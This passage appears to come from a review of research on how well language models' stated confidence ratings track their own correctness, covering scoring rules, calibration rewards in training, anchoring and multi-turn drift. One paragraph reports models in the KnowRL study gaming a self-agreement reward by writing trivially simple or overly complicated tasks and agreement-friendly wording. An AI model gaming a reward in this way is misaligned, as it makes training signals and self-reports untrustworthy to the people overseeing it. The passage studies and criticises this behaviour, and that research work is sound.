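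Existing studies of what models say or choose come close to doing this, but not quite. Ackerman's partial correlations didn't control for how other models did on the same questions, so they could still partly reflect difficulty shared across models. Blandfort and Pawar did control for other models, but the remaining partial correlation of 0.12 was clearest in evaluations of discrimination and of giving in to users, not of factual knowledge.

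## The case that training can make self-ratings valid

Models learn to write self-ratings the same way they learn to write any other text, so on the fourth view a rating's validity depends on what training rewards. Training that never penalizes a rating of 95 percent gives a model no incentive to write anything else, which could explain why so many models' ratings bunch near the top of the scale. If training instead penalizes that rating whenever the answer is wrong, the model may learn to keep high ratings for answers that are usually right.

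Training can reward a model's rating for matching whether its answer was right, or for agreeing with its other ratings of the same thing. Both rewards tend to make repeated ratings more consistent, but only the first penalizes ratings that are consistently wrong.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. The Brier score is the best-known example. For a stated probability *q*, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong. When the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected penalty is

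p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The rating doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the average penalty is lowest when the model states the true probability. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for a rating of 70 and 0.27 for a rating of 95.

Some reasonable-looking penalties are not lowest, on average, when the rating matches the model's chance of being right. One example is the absolute gap between rating and outcome, without the square. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and *q* is the rating divided by 100, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*, or 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is lowest at a rating of 100. Training with this penalty would teach a model to say 100 whenever its chance of being right was above one half.

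A proper scoring rule doesn't give a model information it lacks. If a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its best policy under the Brier score is to rate every answer at its overall success rate, so even optimal training can end in a fixed response like the constant 70. A fall in calibration error therefore doesn't show that training has made ratings informative unless AUROC also rises.

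### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Developers of reasoning models usually give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and overconfidence costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence after each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

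reward = C − (q − C)²

Here *C* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer rated at 90 percent scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if rated at 90 percent and −0.01 if rated at 10 percent.

Training can't use the penalty alone, because the model could then give an answer it knew to be wrong, rate it at zero and receive no penalty. With the full reward, a model that states its true chance *p* of being right expects to earn *p*², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and rating it honestly. Damani and colleagues show that this doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier penalty, an honestly rated answer with an even chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by an answer that the model knew to be wrong and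 rated at zero.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of these questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

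| Training | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, six new sets | Calibration error, six new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier rating the answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

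The model rewarded only for right answers behaved almost exactly like one that rates every answer at 100. It got 37.0 percent of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, the values that constant certainty would produce. The calibration reward changed this while reducing accuracy only slightly, from 63.0 to 62.1 percent.

Much of the improvement came from lowering the ratings. The Brier score on HotpotQA fell to 0.21, but a constant rating of 62 would have scored about 0.24. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the ratings became informative, and it largely persisted on the new tasks. Even so, the trained ratings had an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, slightly below the 0.72 for the average probability the correctness-only model gave to the words of its answers.

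Damani and colleagues' prompt told the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before rating itself, so they also tested whether the reward or the prompt had improved calibration. When the model trained only for correctness wrote this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

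Training on mathematics worked less well. The model's ratings had an AUROC of 0.67 on maths problems and 0.60 on other subjects, while separate classifiers reached 0.78 on maths. A short warm-up on written analyses of uncertainty raised the model's scores to 0.78 and 0.66, but its accuracy on the other subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 percent. When the trained models gave different answers to the same unfamiliar question on different attempts, their confidence in these answers often added up to more than 100 percent, although only one could be right.

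### ConfTuner

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied the Brier score more directly. Reinforcement learning scores only the rating that the model happens to state on each attempt. ConfTuner takes the model's probability for each possible rating from 0 to 100 and calculates the average Brier penalty across all of them:

loss = Σ (probability of stating i percent) × (C − i/100)²

If an answer has a 66.7 percent chance of being right, the model minimizes its expected penalty by rating it 67 every time. The method needs only a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, not an estimate of the true probability, and Li and colleagues used just 2,000 training questions.

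Three small models were trained on HotpotQA and tested on both HotpotQA and four unfamiliar question sets. The table gives the results before and after training, with the four unfamiliar sets averaged.

| Model | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, new sets | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
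| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

AUROC on the new sets rose by 0.08 to 0.13, which is hard to explain if the models learned only the overall success rate on HotpotQA. The gains were uneven, though, and Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps, stayed close to 0.5. Qwen's ratings were still far too high on HotpotQA itself, even though stating the true probability would have minimized the loss. The mathematical result describes the best possible outcome of training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that data and training methods affect how close a real model gets.

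Another of their tests raises doubts about whether the trained ratings reflect self-knowledge. They trained the Llama model to rate answers written by GPT-4o, a much more capable model. Llama's ratings had an average AUROC of 0.63 and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.59 and 0.16 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. About three quarters of the AUROC gain came from StrategyQA, so the advantage wasn't general. Even so, the same training can produce ratings for text that the model didn't write, and those ratings can't depend on the model's knowledge of having written the answers.

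The classifier in Damani and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion. They trained a separate copy of the untrained model to rate the correctness-only model's answers from their text, and on HotpotQA it did nearly as well as a model rating itself. On new tasks the self-rating model did clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model rating its own answers may draw on the internal activity that produced them, but that written reasoning about uncertainty or the changing conditions of reinforcement learning could also explain the difference. An outcome reward makes ratings better predictors of errors, but the reward is the same whether a rating comes from self-knowledge, checking the answer or recognizing hard questions.

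### Whether the gains carry over

If training improves a model's access to its own knowledge, the benefit should appear in any task that uses that knowledge. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this with two tasks. In one, the model answered a question and rated its confidence. In the other, it saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly.

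To make training examples, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B answer each question several times and measured their sampling agreement. They set the confidence target for each level of agreement to how often answers at that level were right. For instance, if answers that came up in eight out of ten samples were right 60 percent of the time, the target would be about 60, not 80. For the comparison task, the model learned to choose the question with the higher agreement.

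Training on ratings worked well on new questions of the kind used in training. On school maths problems, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy barely changed, so the AUROC rose because the ratings improved, not because the model made a different set of errors. The next table shows the AUROC of its ratings on three unfamiliar question sets, after training on a mixture of trivia, maths and expert exam questions.

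| Test questions | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The gains carried over to new subjects but were smaller, and the gain for law was not statistically significant. Training on comparisons did not improve ratings. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so if the model had gained a better sense of which questions it can answer, that should have raised its AUROC even if it had not learned which numbers to use. Training on ratings also transferred poorly to comparisons. The model got no better at choosing the question with the higher sampling agreement, although on medical questions it got better at choosing the one it went on to answer correctly.

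Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned rating and comparing as separate routines. Training on both tasks together gave the best ratings in both models, which they interpret as a sign that the tasks partly share representations. The evidence for sharing is less clear for Llama, whose comparisons were slightly worse after joint training than after training on comparisons alone. For the fourth view, the finding of separate routines means that validity is specific to how the model is asked. A developer who trains a model to give good percentages can't assume that its other judgements about its knowledge have improved.

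Nearly all of this work also concerns single answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that none of the earlier calibration training it reviews was aimed at predicting whether an agent will eventually succeed at a long task, which a user needs to know before leaving the agent to work alone.

### Why outcome rewards can leave ratings bunched

Two papers from September 2026 found that models can keep using only a few ratings even when training rewards calibration. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied three recent open models, including Qwen3-8B, and found that fewer than 5 percent of the models' ratings were below 50 percent before any calibration training. They then trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with Damani and colleagues' reward. Its calibration error fell, but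 its AUROC did not rise. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

The cause they propose is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. A model that almost never states 30 percent gets almost no evidence that 30 would have earned more. Let π(i) be the probability that the model states rating *i*, u(i) the expected reward for doing so, and J its average reward over all ratings. The pressure that training puts on the model to state *i* more often is

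π(i) × (u(i) − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30 percent chance of being right and the model chooses between only two ratings, 95 and 30. If it gives each rating half the time, the training pressure towards 30 is about 0.106. If it gives 95 in 98 percent of cases, the pressure falls to about 0.008, roughly a thirteenth as strong, even though its ratings are much worse and changing them would help more. Training may instead lower calibration error by shifting the model among the few high ratings it already uses, without teaching it which answers deserve a low one.

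Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target rating halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 40 of 50 attempts, the right answers get a target of 90 percent and the wrong ones 40, for an average of 80. The model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time, so 61 percent of the targets are exactly 0 or 100. Wang and colleagues therefore draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. They train the model to give its wrong answers low ratings, but not to imitate the reasoning in those answers. Across 16 sets of questions, this stage improved both calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

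These results don't fully agree with those of Damani and colleagues, whose reward raised AUROC on HotpotQA without such a stage. Their model's ratings were also very high before training, so starting with bunched ratings doesn't always prevent improvement. The studies used different models, subjects and prompts, and a question with a missing paragraph may give a much plainer reason for doubt than a maths problem.

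Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that the problem is stating confidence as text at all. They measured how many different ratings a model effectively uses by squaring the share of answers given each rating, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the sum. A model that rates half its answers 95 and the rest 100 scores 2. Models scored below 10 with or without a calibration reward, and right and wrong answers often got the same rating.

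Random variation in a model's ratings of the same answer also increases its expected Brier penalty by the variance of those ratings. The model can avoid this increase by always giving that answer the same rating. The penalty doesn't require it to give different answers the same rating, but Fan and colleagues found that models tended to do so in practice.

Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two special symbols, one for high confidence and one for low, and measures confidence as the model's relative probability of producing the first. This value can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly. In their tests on mathematics and programming, CREDO gave the best calibration of the methods they compared. But it partly departs from the fourth view, because the confidence no longer appears in the model's answer. Like P(IK), it reaches users only if a developer reads it from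 the model's output probabilities and displays it.

### A training set with almost no low ratings

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows how easily training can produce a fixed response. Cacioli wanted Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply how likely it was to answer a question correctly, which would otherwise take ten attempts to estimate. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the confidence target for each question, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. The targets reflect correctness and not just agreement among the samples, because a question that got the same wrong answer ten times had a target of 5 percent.

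To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli followed the registered plan and kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right. This filter removed 893 questions, including all those the model had got wrong every time, and left 1,107, nearly all with a target of 95 percent. The model could fit these examples almost perfectly by always giving a rating of 95, and it learned to do so. On 1,000 new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and 98.4 percent of its ratings were at the ceiling.

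Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter. This run was not part of the registered plan, so it is weaker evidence. The model gave 494 of the new questions a rating of 5 and 498 a rating of 95, and almost never used a rating in between. It was right on 22.3 percent of the answers it rated 5 and 77.1 percent of those it rated 95. The ratings were too extreme, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than a measure based on token probabilities did (AUROC of 0.77 versus 0.70). The model learned two levels because it had got 84.6 percent of the training questions either always right or always wrong.

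A control run makes this result more convincing. Cacioli trained another copy on the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence targets across questions. Its training included just as many low ratings and just as many examples of the format, but its AUROC was 0.50. The unfiltered model must therefore have learned something about which questions go with which ratings.

The shuffled targets can't show what the model learned. As Cacioli acknowledges, it may have picked up surface features of the questions it always got wrong. Training a copy on another model's record would help settle this. If that copy predicted Gemma's errors just as well, the trained ratings would support the third view as much as the fourth.

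Training also reduced the model's accuracy on trivia from 57.2 to 49.7 percent. Accuracy fell just as much in the filtered run, where none of the most common answers were false, so the false answers in the unfiltered data don't seem to explain the drop. On MMLU, the general exam, accuracy rose from 54.2 to 77.4 percent, while AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. A few thousand trivia answers can't have taught the model that much about exam subjects, so the change in accuracy probably has more to do with the format of its replies, which also changed. The change in accuracy makes the AUROC figures before and after training hard to compare.

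### KnowRL and the reward for agreeing with oneself

All the methods so far use an answer key somewhere. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to do without one during training by rewarding a model for consistent judgements. The model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself. It then judges each task eight times, and the reward is the share of judgements that match the majority:

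reward = (number of judgements matching the majority) ÷ 8

The reward is 1 if all eight judgements agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. A model that judges every task feasible always gets a reward of 1, even if it can't do any of them.

If a model can complete a task in three attempts out of ten, it does best under the Brier score by stating 30 percent. Under the agreement reward, it does best by always giving the answer it already leans towards, whether "feasible" or "infeasible", so the reward makes it more certain of that judgement.

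Training a model to follow its own majority judgment could still be useful if the majority is usually right. If a model judges every task correctly in six of eight attempts, this training would raise its accuracy from 75 to 100 percent. Kale and Dhami rely on a similar assumption when they argue that models can already judge their limits and that training only has to strengthen this ability. But for any task the model misjudges in six of eight attempts, the same training would make it wrong every time. The reward is identical in both cases, so the assumption needs independent support.

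Kale and Dhami noticed during training that the models were exploiting the reward by writing overly simple or overly complicated tasks and using wording that made agreement more likely. They added three filters, which removed tasks too similar to earlier ones, tasks with words such as "image" or "video" that point to something a text model obviously can't do, and tasks in unnatural language. The filters keep the tasks varied and readable, but they don't check whether a judgement is correct or stop the model from giving every task the same judgement.

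The published settings also list a temperature of zero for the judgements. At that temperature, the eight judgements would almost always be identical whatever the task, so the reward could hardly distinguish between tasks.

The researchers trained two small models for 30 rounds and tested them in two ways. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Consistency before | Consistency after | SelfAware F1 before | SelfAware F1 after |
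|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6 | 43.0 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 48.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |

Kale and Dhami report gains of up to 28 percent in accuracy and 12 percent in F1. These percentages are relative to the starting scores, and the absolute gains are about 9 points in accuracy and 6 to 7 points in F1.

The consistency test comes from Kale and Nadadur (2025), who in *Line of Duty* let models set their own limits and measured how consistently they kept to them. A model writes a task that it says is feasible or infeasible and later classifies the task again, without ever attempting it. Kale and Dhami use "accuracy" to mean the agreement between these two judgements. If the test required only a matching label, a model that always answered "feasible" when reclassifying tasks would match half the labels in an evenly divided set, which is more than either trained model managed.

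This kind of score can rise without any gain in ability. In *Can I understand what I create?* (2024), models produced something to a specification and then checked their own work. Telling them to act as experts raised their self-knowledge score, which measured consistency between the two steps, but improved neither what they produced nor how accurately they checked it. The consistency may also be fragile. *Mirage of Mastery* reports that models' feasibility judgements were inconsistent in over 45 percent of cases when researchers slightly altered tasks in science, medicine and related fields.

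The SelfAware dataset has labels that the model didn't write. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 1,032 questions that nobody can answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and 2,337 that anyone could answer from Wikipedia. They tested whether models could tell the two kinds apart. This reveals little about whether a model can judge its own knowledge, since GPT-4 answered only 42.64 percent of the "answerable" questions correctly, and a model that honestly said it didn't know the answer to one of these would lose marks. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that sorting these questions is mainly reading comprehension, because the model only has to recognize what kind of question it is.

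The F1 scores themselves are not impressive either. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model catches with the share of its "unanswerable" verdicts that are right:

F1 = 2 × (share caught × share right) ÷ (share caught + share right)

Kale and Dhami used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. If they scored the test as its creators did, a model that called every question unanswerable would get an F1 of 66.7 percent, because it would catch all the unanswerable ones and be right half the time. Llama scored below that level, and Qwen scored less than two points above it. The models did not call every question answerable, since that would have scored zero. But a model could have gained several points just by saying "unanswerable" more often.

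Neither test checks whether a model can do the tasks it calls feasible. The study checked this only when preparing the 100 examples that guided the models' task writing. The models attempted 50 tasks they had called feasible, three times each, and graduate students checked the results. For the other 50, the students checked only the models' explanations of why the tasks were infeasible.

Those explanations can concern something other than ability. The trained Qwen model labelled as infeasible a task to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. A model may well decline that task, but it could probably write the code. Llama's example of an infeasible task was to establish the exact cause of the Permian–Triassic extinction beyond dispute, which no expert can do either. A direct test would be to give a model new tasks of the kinds it labels feasible and infeasible,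 mark its attempts, and compare its success rates. The test would also need tasks that other models can do but this one can't, to distinguish self-knowledge from knowledge of which tasks are difficult in general.

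## What repeated agreement and shrinking variance show

When a model rates the same answer many times, its ratings may move closer together because noise is decreasing and the model is settling on what it knows, or because it is increasingly giving a fixed response out of habit. Falling variance is consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them requires other observations.

### Three ways for ratings to become steadier

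Suppose a model answers four questions, and its true chances of being right are 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. It rates each answer many times, and its average ratings are 71, 77, 83 and 89. These averages are much too high but in the right order. The between-question variance is 45. If the repeat variance is 55, reliability is 45 ÷ (45 + 55), or 0.45.

The repeat variance later fell to 5. The table shows three changes that could have caused this. Its last row gives the AUROC a user would get from the average ratings.

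| | At first | Less noise | Anchoring | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratings | 71, 77, 83, 89 | 71, 77, 83, 89 | 77, 89, 71, 83 | 90, 90, 90, 90 |
| Between-question variance | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Repeat variance | 55 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reliability | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Correlation with true chances | 1 | 1 | 0 | Undefined |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Of the three changes, only reducing noise makes the ratings more useful. It leaves the averages where they were and brings each rating closer to them, so the correlation between a single rating and the true chance of being right rises from 0.67 (√0.45) to 0.95 (√0.90).

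With anchoring, each question's ratings stay close to a number that appeared early in the conversation. In the table, those numbers are the original averages in a different order, so reliability is 0.90, the same as with less noise. The average rating is also 80 in both cases, so comparing the model's overall confidence with its overall accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two either.

This can happen without an unusual first rating. The standard deviation of repeated ratings was initially 7.4 points, so a first rating of 77 for the question that averages 71, or of 89 for the one that averages 77, is within ordinary variation. If the model then stays close to that first rating, later ratings preserve the error instead of averaging it out.

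A correlation of exactly zero would be bad luck, however. If a model anchors on its own first ratings, those ratings have an expected variance of 45 + 55 = 100 across many questions, and the later ones differ from them with a variance of 5. Someone who calculated reliability from one conversation per question would get 100 ÷ 105, or 0.95, so reliability would seem to have doubled. Validity, measured as the correlation with the true chances, would still be about 0.67, the same as for a single noisy rating.

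In a collapse, the model gives nearly the same rating to every question, so reliability is zero even though repeated ratings differ by only about 2 points. Training can cause a collapse, and a reward for self-agreement, such as KnowRL's, does not prevent it. Lowering the temperature can also cause one. For example, a model might rate one answer 90 in six out of ten attempts and 70 in the other four, and rate a second answer 90 in nine attempts and 70 in one. The averages are 82 and 88, so the ratings contain some information. At temperature zero, the model rates both answers 90 every time.

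### Telling the three apart

In a fresh conversation, the model can't see its earlier ratings. If the noise has really fallen, ratings from separate conversations will still lie within a few points of 71, 77, 83 and 89. If the model was anchoring on its own first rating, the repeat variance will return to about 55. Using separate conversations will also remove a collapse that develops only as a conversation goes on, but not one caused by training. The temperature has to be the same in both settings, or a sampling difference could be mistaken for an effect of the conversation.

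Researchers can also supply the starting number themselves. They might mention 40 in some conversations and 90 in others, then compare the later ratings of the same answer:

pull of the starting number = (average rating after 90 − average rating after 40) ÷ (90 − 40)

A pull of 0 means the starting number had no effect, and 1 means the model followed it completely. If the ratings average 85 after the high number and 60 after the low one, the pull is 0.5. If the ratings have become less noisy or have collapsed completely, the pull should be close to 0, and the spread between questions then distinguishes those two cases.

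A test of anchoring should use a number that the model has no good reason to follow. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) does this for factual estimates by comparing answers given without an anchor to answers given after a high or low number from an unrelated random-number generator. Moving towards the random number is a bias. In other conditions, the same numbers come from a "reliable reference source", so moving towards them can be sensible. The study notes that a model that knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore numbers from either source, so anchoring is easiest to detect where the model is unsure.

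Recent models still anchor on numbers in a prompt. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models, and anchoring was the only bias examined that went in the direction typical of people. Giving the models more room to reason didn't reduce it. Telling them to restate every number before answering reduced it slightly on all five anchoring tasks, but with so few tasks the result fell just short of statistical significance. Anchoring may also affect self-ratings, but these tasks didn't ask for any, so they don't show how large the effect would be.

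The next step is to split the variance by source. One conversation per question can't do this, because a number specific to that conversation looks like a property of the question. With several conversations per question and several ratings in each, the spread has three parts, which come from questions, from conversations about the same question, and from repeats within a conversation. Reliability across conversations is then

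question variance ÷ (question variance + conversation variance ÷ *c* + repeat variance ÷ (*c* × *r*))

where *c* is the number of conversations and *r* the number of ratings in each. For a model that anchors on its own first rating, the three variances in the example are 45, 55 and 5. Ten ratings in a single conversation give a reliability of 0.45. One rating in each of ten conversations gives 0.88. The number of ratings is the same, but only the second arrangement averages out the accidental starting points.

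Ratings can pass all three checks and still be wrong. A model might rate its answers to short questions at 89 and its answers to long ones at 71 in every conversation, whatever number the user mentions first and regardless of whether the answers are correct. To find out whether higher ratings go with more correct answers, researchers have to grade the answers, preferably over several attempts at each question.

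### The drift study

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, compared three conditions. In the first, the model received a question once in a fresh conversation. In the second, the question led to a five-turn conversation in which the user asked for more detail or for the reasons behind the answer. In the third, the model received the original question five times in separate conversations. Comparing the last two conditions should show how much of any change comes from the conversation and how much is ordinary variation.

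The preregistered prediction was that confidence would rise as the conversation went on. The table gives the average change from the first rating to the fifth in percentage points, with its standard deviation across questions in brackets.

| Model | Continuing conversation | Fresh conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 (5.1) | −0.4 (1.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 (0.4) | +0.2 (2.0) |
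| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 (2.0) | −0.6 (1.5) |

Only Claude's change in the continuing conversation was statistically significant, and it went the other way. Gemini's result looks most like anchoring, since its ratings varied much less within a conversation than between separate, fresh conversations. For Claude and GPT-5.2, the changes varied more in the continuing conversation, the opposite of what anchoring on the first rating would produce.

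These results are all too weak to rely on. Each model had only 15 questions in the continuing condition, five factual, five technical and five open-ended. Confidence on the factual questions was already close to 100 percent and didn't change, so those questions were of little use for detecting drift or anchoring. Nearly all of Claude's average change comes from the five open-ended questions, where its confidence fell by 9.4 points.

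The follow-up questions may not have been neutral either. One asked what the model was most and least confident about, which invites doubt. Harshavardhan says the confidence ratings came from this question, but also says that it appeared only once per conversation, at a random position, so it is unclear how the study obtained ratings at both the first and the fifth turn.

The calibration results are weaker still. The study defines open-ended questions as having no single correct answer, yet it marks the answers right or wrong and includes them in the calibration error. Gemini's error over the five turns was 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333. These values are very close to what we would expect if the model was almost certain of all 15 answers each turn and 5, 3, 5, 1 and 5 of them were marked wrong. The changes between turns may be due more to the marking than to the model.

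In the fresh conversations, Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 on the first repeat to 0.005 on the second and stayed there. A change in the marking or the data processing is a more likely cause than the study's explanation, a natural improvement that a continuing conversation prevents. Fresh conversations share no memory, so the model had no way to improve from one to the next.

Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. For Gemini's change in confidence, the abstract gives a *t* statistic of 0.38 and the main text gives 1.47. An appendix gives the effect size as 0.379, so the abstract may have reported that instead of the *t* statistic. The effect sizes for calibration error match an analysis of seven questions per model, not the 15 reported. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since Claude's falling confidence, GPT-5.2's slightly rising confidence and Gemini's unchanged confidence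 all count as forms of the same effect. The design is worth testing again with more questions that have definite answers and are hard for the models.

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) adds a control to this kind of experiment by giving models either hints that helped with a question or placebo hints that contained no useful information. A rating that follows the evidence should change after real hints but not after placebos. Most measures responded more to real hints. But on one open-ended guessing task, stated confidence was unstable across conditions, and P(True) rose by an average of 5.6 points after placebo hints, significantly in two of four comparisons. A rating can therefore rise just because the conversation has continued. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes calculating calibration error separately at each turn,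 which would make such a rise visible.

### When a model can see its own earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) report a better experiment on earlier replies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. It relies on being able to ask a model a question, record its answer and confidence, and then ask again without the model remembering either, which is impossible with people.

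The main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and then a second prompt asked for its final answer. In some trials this prompt showed the model's first answer, and in others it replaced that answer with "xx". The prompt also included advice that the researchers had invented and attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx".

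The model changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. Showing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on average with the first answer hidden but 0.21 too high with the answer visible, although the visible answer added no new information.

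In that last condition the model never changed its answer, so sampling agreement measured inside these conversations would have been 100 percent. But Kumaran and colleagues had chosen the alternatives so that the model would get about three quarters of the questions right, which means roughly a quarter of its consistent answers were wrong.

The researchers also tested whether the model was simply copying. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5 percent of the wrong answers but only 8.8 percent of its own correct ones, so its answers still depended on the question. In another experiment, the prompt included the same kind of earlier answer but attributed it to another model. The rate of changes was then about the same whether the answer was visible (33.2 percent) or hidden (31.3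 percent). The effect therefore seems to depend on the answer being the model's own, which distinguishes it from anchoring on any visible number or answer.

The model was much less steady when the adviser disagreed with it. When its first answer was hidden, it switched in 85.0 percent of trials, and its confidence changed 2.6 times as much as the stated accuracy of the advice justified. When it could see its first answer, it still switched in 39.2 percent. A model that is perfectly consistent when unchallenged can therefore still give up its answer too easily under disagreement.

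This result has limited implications for self-ratings because the model saw an earlier answer, not an earlier rating, and the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities. Kumaran later warned that token probabilities and stated confidence are not interchangeable, so the rise of 0.21 can't be applied to a model's stated percentages.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* presented each option of a multiple-choice question as either the model's own answer or the user's, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Across six models, stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and ratings on a scale of verbal labels averaged 27 points higher. The effect on percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

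The test covered all four options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and many were not what the model would have chosen. The extra confidence therefore can't come from knowledge that led to the answer. If a user asks for another rating later in the same conversation, the answer is still attributed to the model, and the same bias can raise every repeated rating. The ratings will agree partly because they share this bias.

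### Comparison with documents that experts have scored

The rating method itself can also supply reference points, and these may help. In *Have (A)I Seen this Before?*, Deshpande, Cerezci and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how well they knew 15 topics. The models gave direct confidence scores, for instance from 1 to 5, or ranked the topics against one another. In a third method, anchored ranking, a model compared each document with a set of documents that human experts had already scored.

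The researchers then compared the results with expert ratings using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the items. Anchored rankings matched the expert ratings most closely, with correlations from 0.74 to 1.0, followed by ordinary rankings and then direct scores. The researchers conclude that relative judgements provide a signal of what models know about themselves.

For anchored rankings, though, the experts supplied both the reference points and the standard for judging the results, so the correlation would be high under either of two explanations. The comparison may have helped each model express information it already had about its own knowledge. Or the scored documents may have shown the model what the experts regarded as familiar or obscure, and the model sorted the remaining documents accordingly.

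To raise the correlation this much, the anchors must have improved the order of the model's ratings, perhaps by conveying the experts' idea of what makes a topic well known. Learning which numbers the experts use can't explain the increase by itself, because Spearman's correlation stays the same when the numbers change but their order doesn't. Finer distinctions can't explain much of the increase either. A model that used only the scores 4 and 5 for 15 topics, but gave all the better-known ones a 5, could still reach a correlation of 0.87 with a strict ranking.

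The study compares the model's self-ratings with experts' estimates of what a language model knows and with the number of search results for each topic, which measures how much has been written about it. Neither shows whether the model answers questions on the topic correctly. With 15 topics, the correlations are also imprecise, and a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.37 to 0.91.

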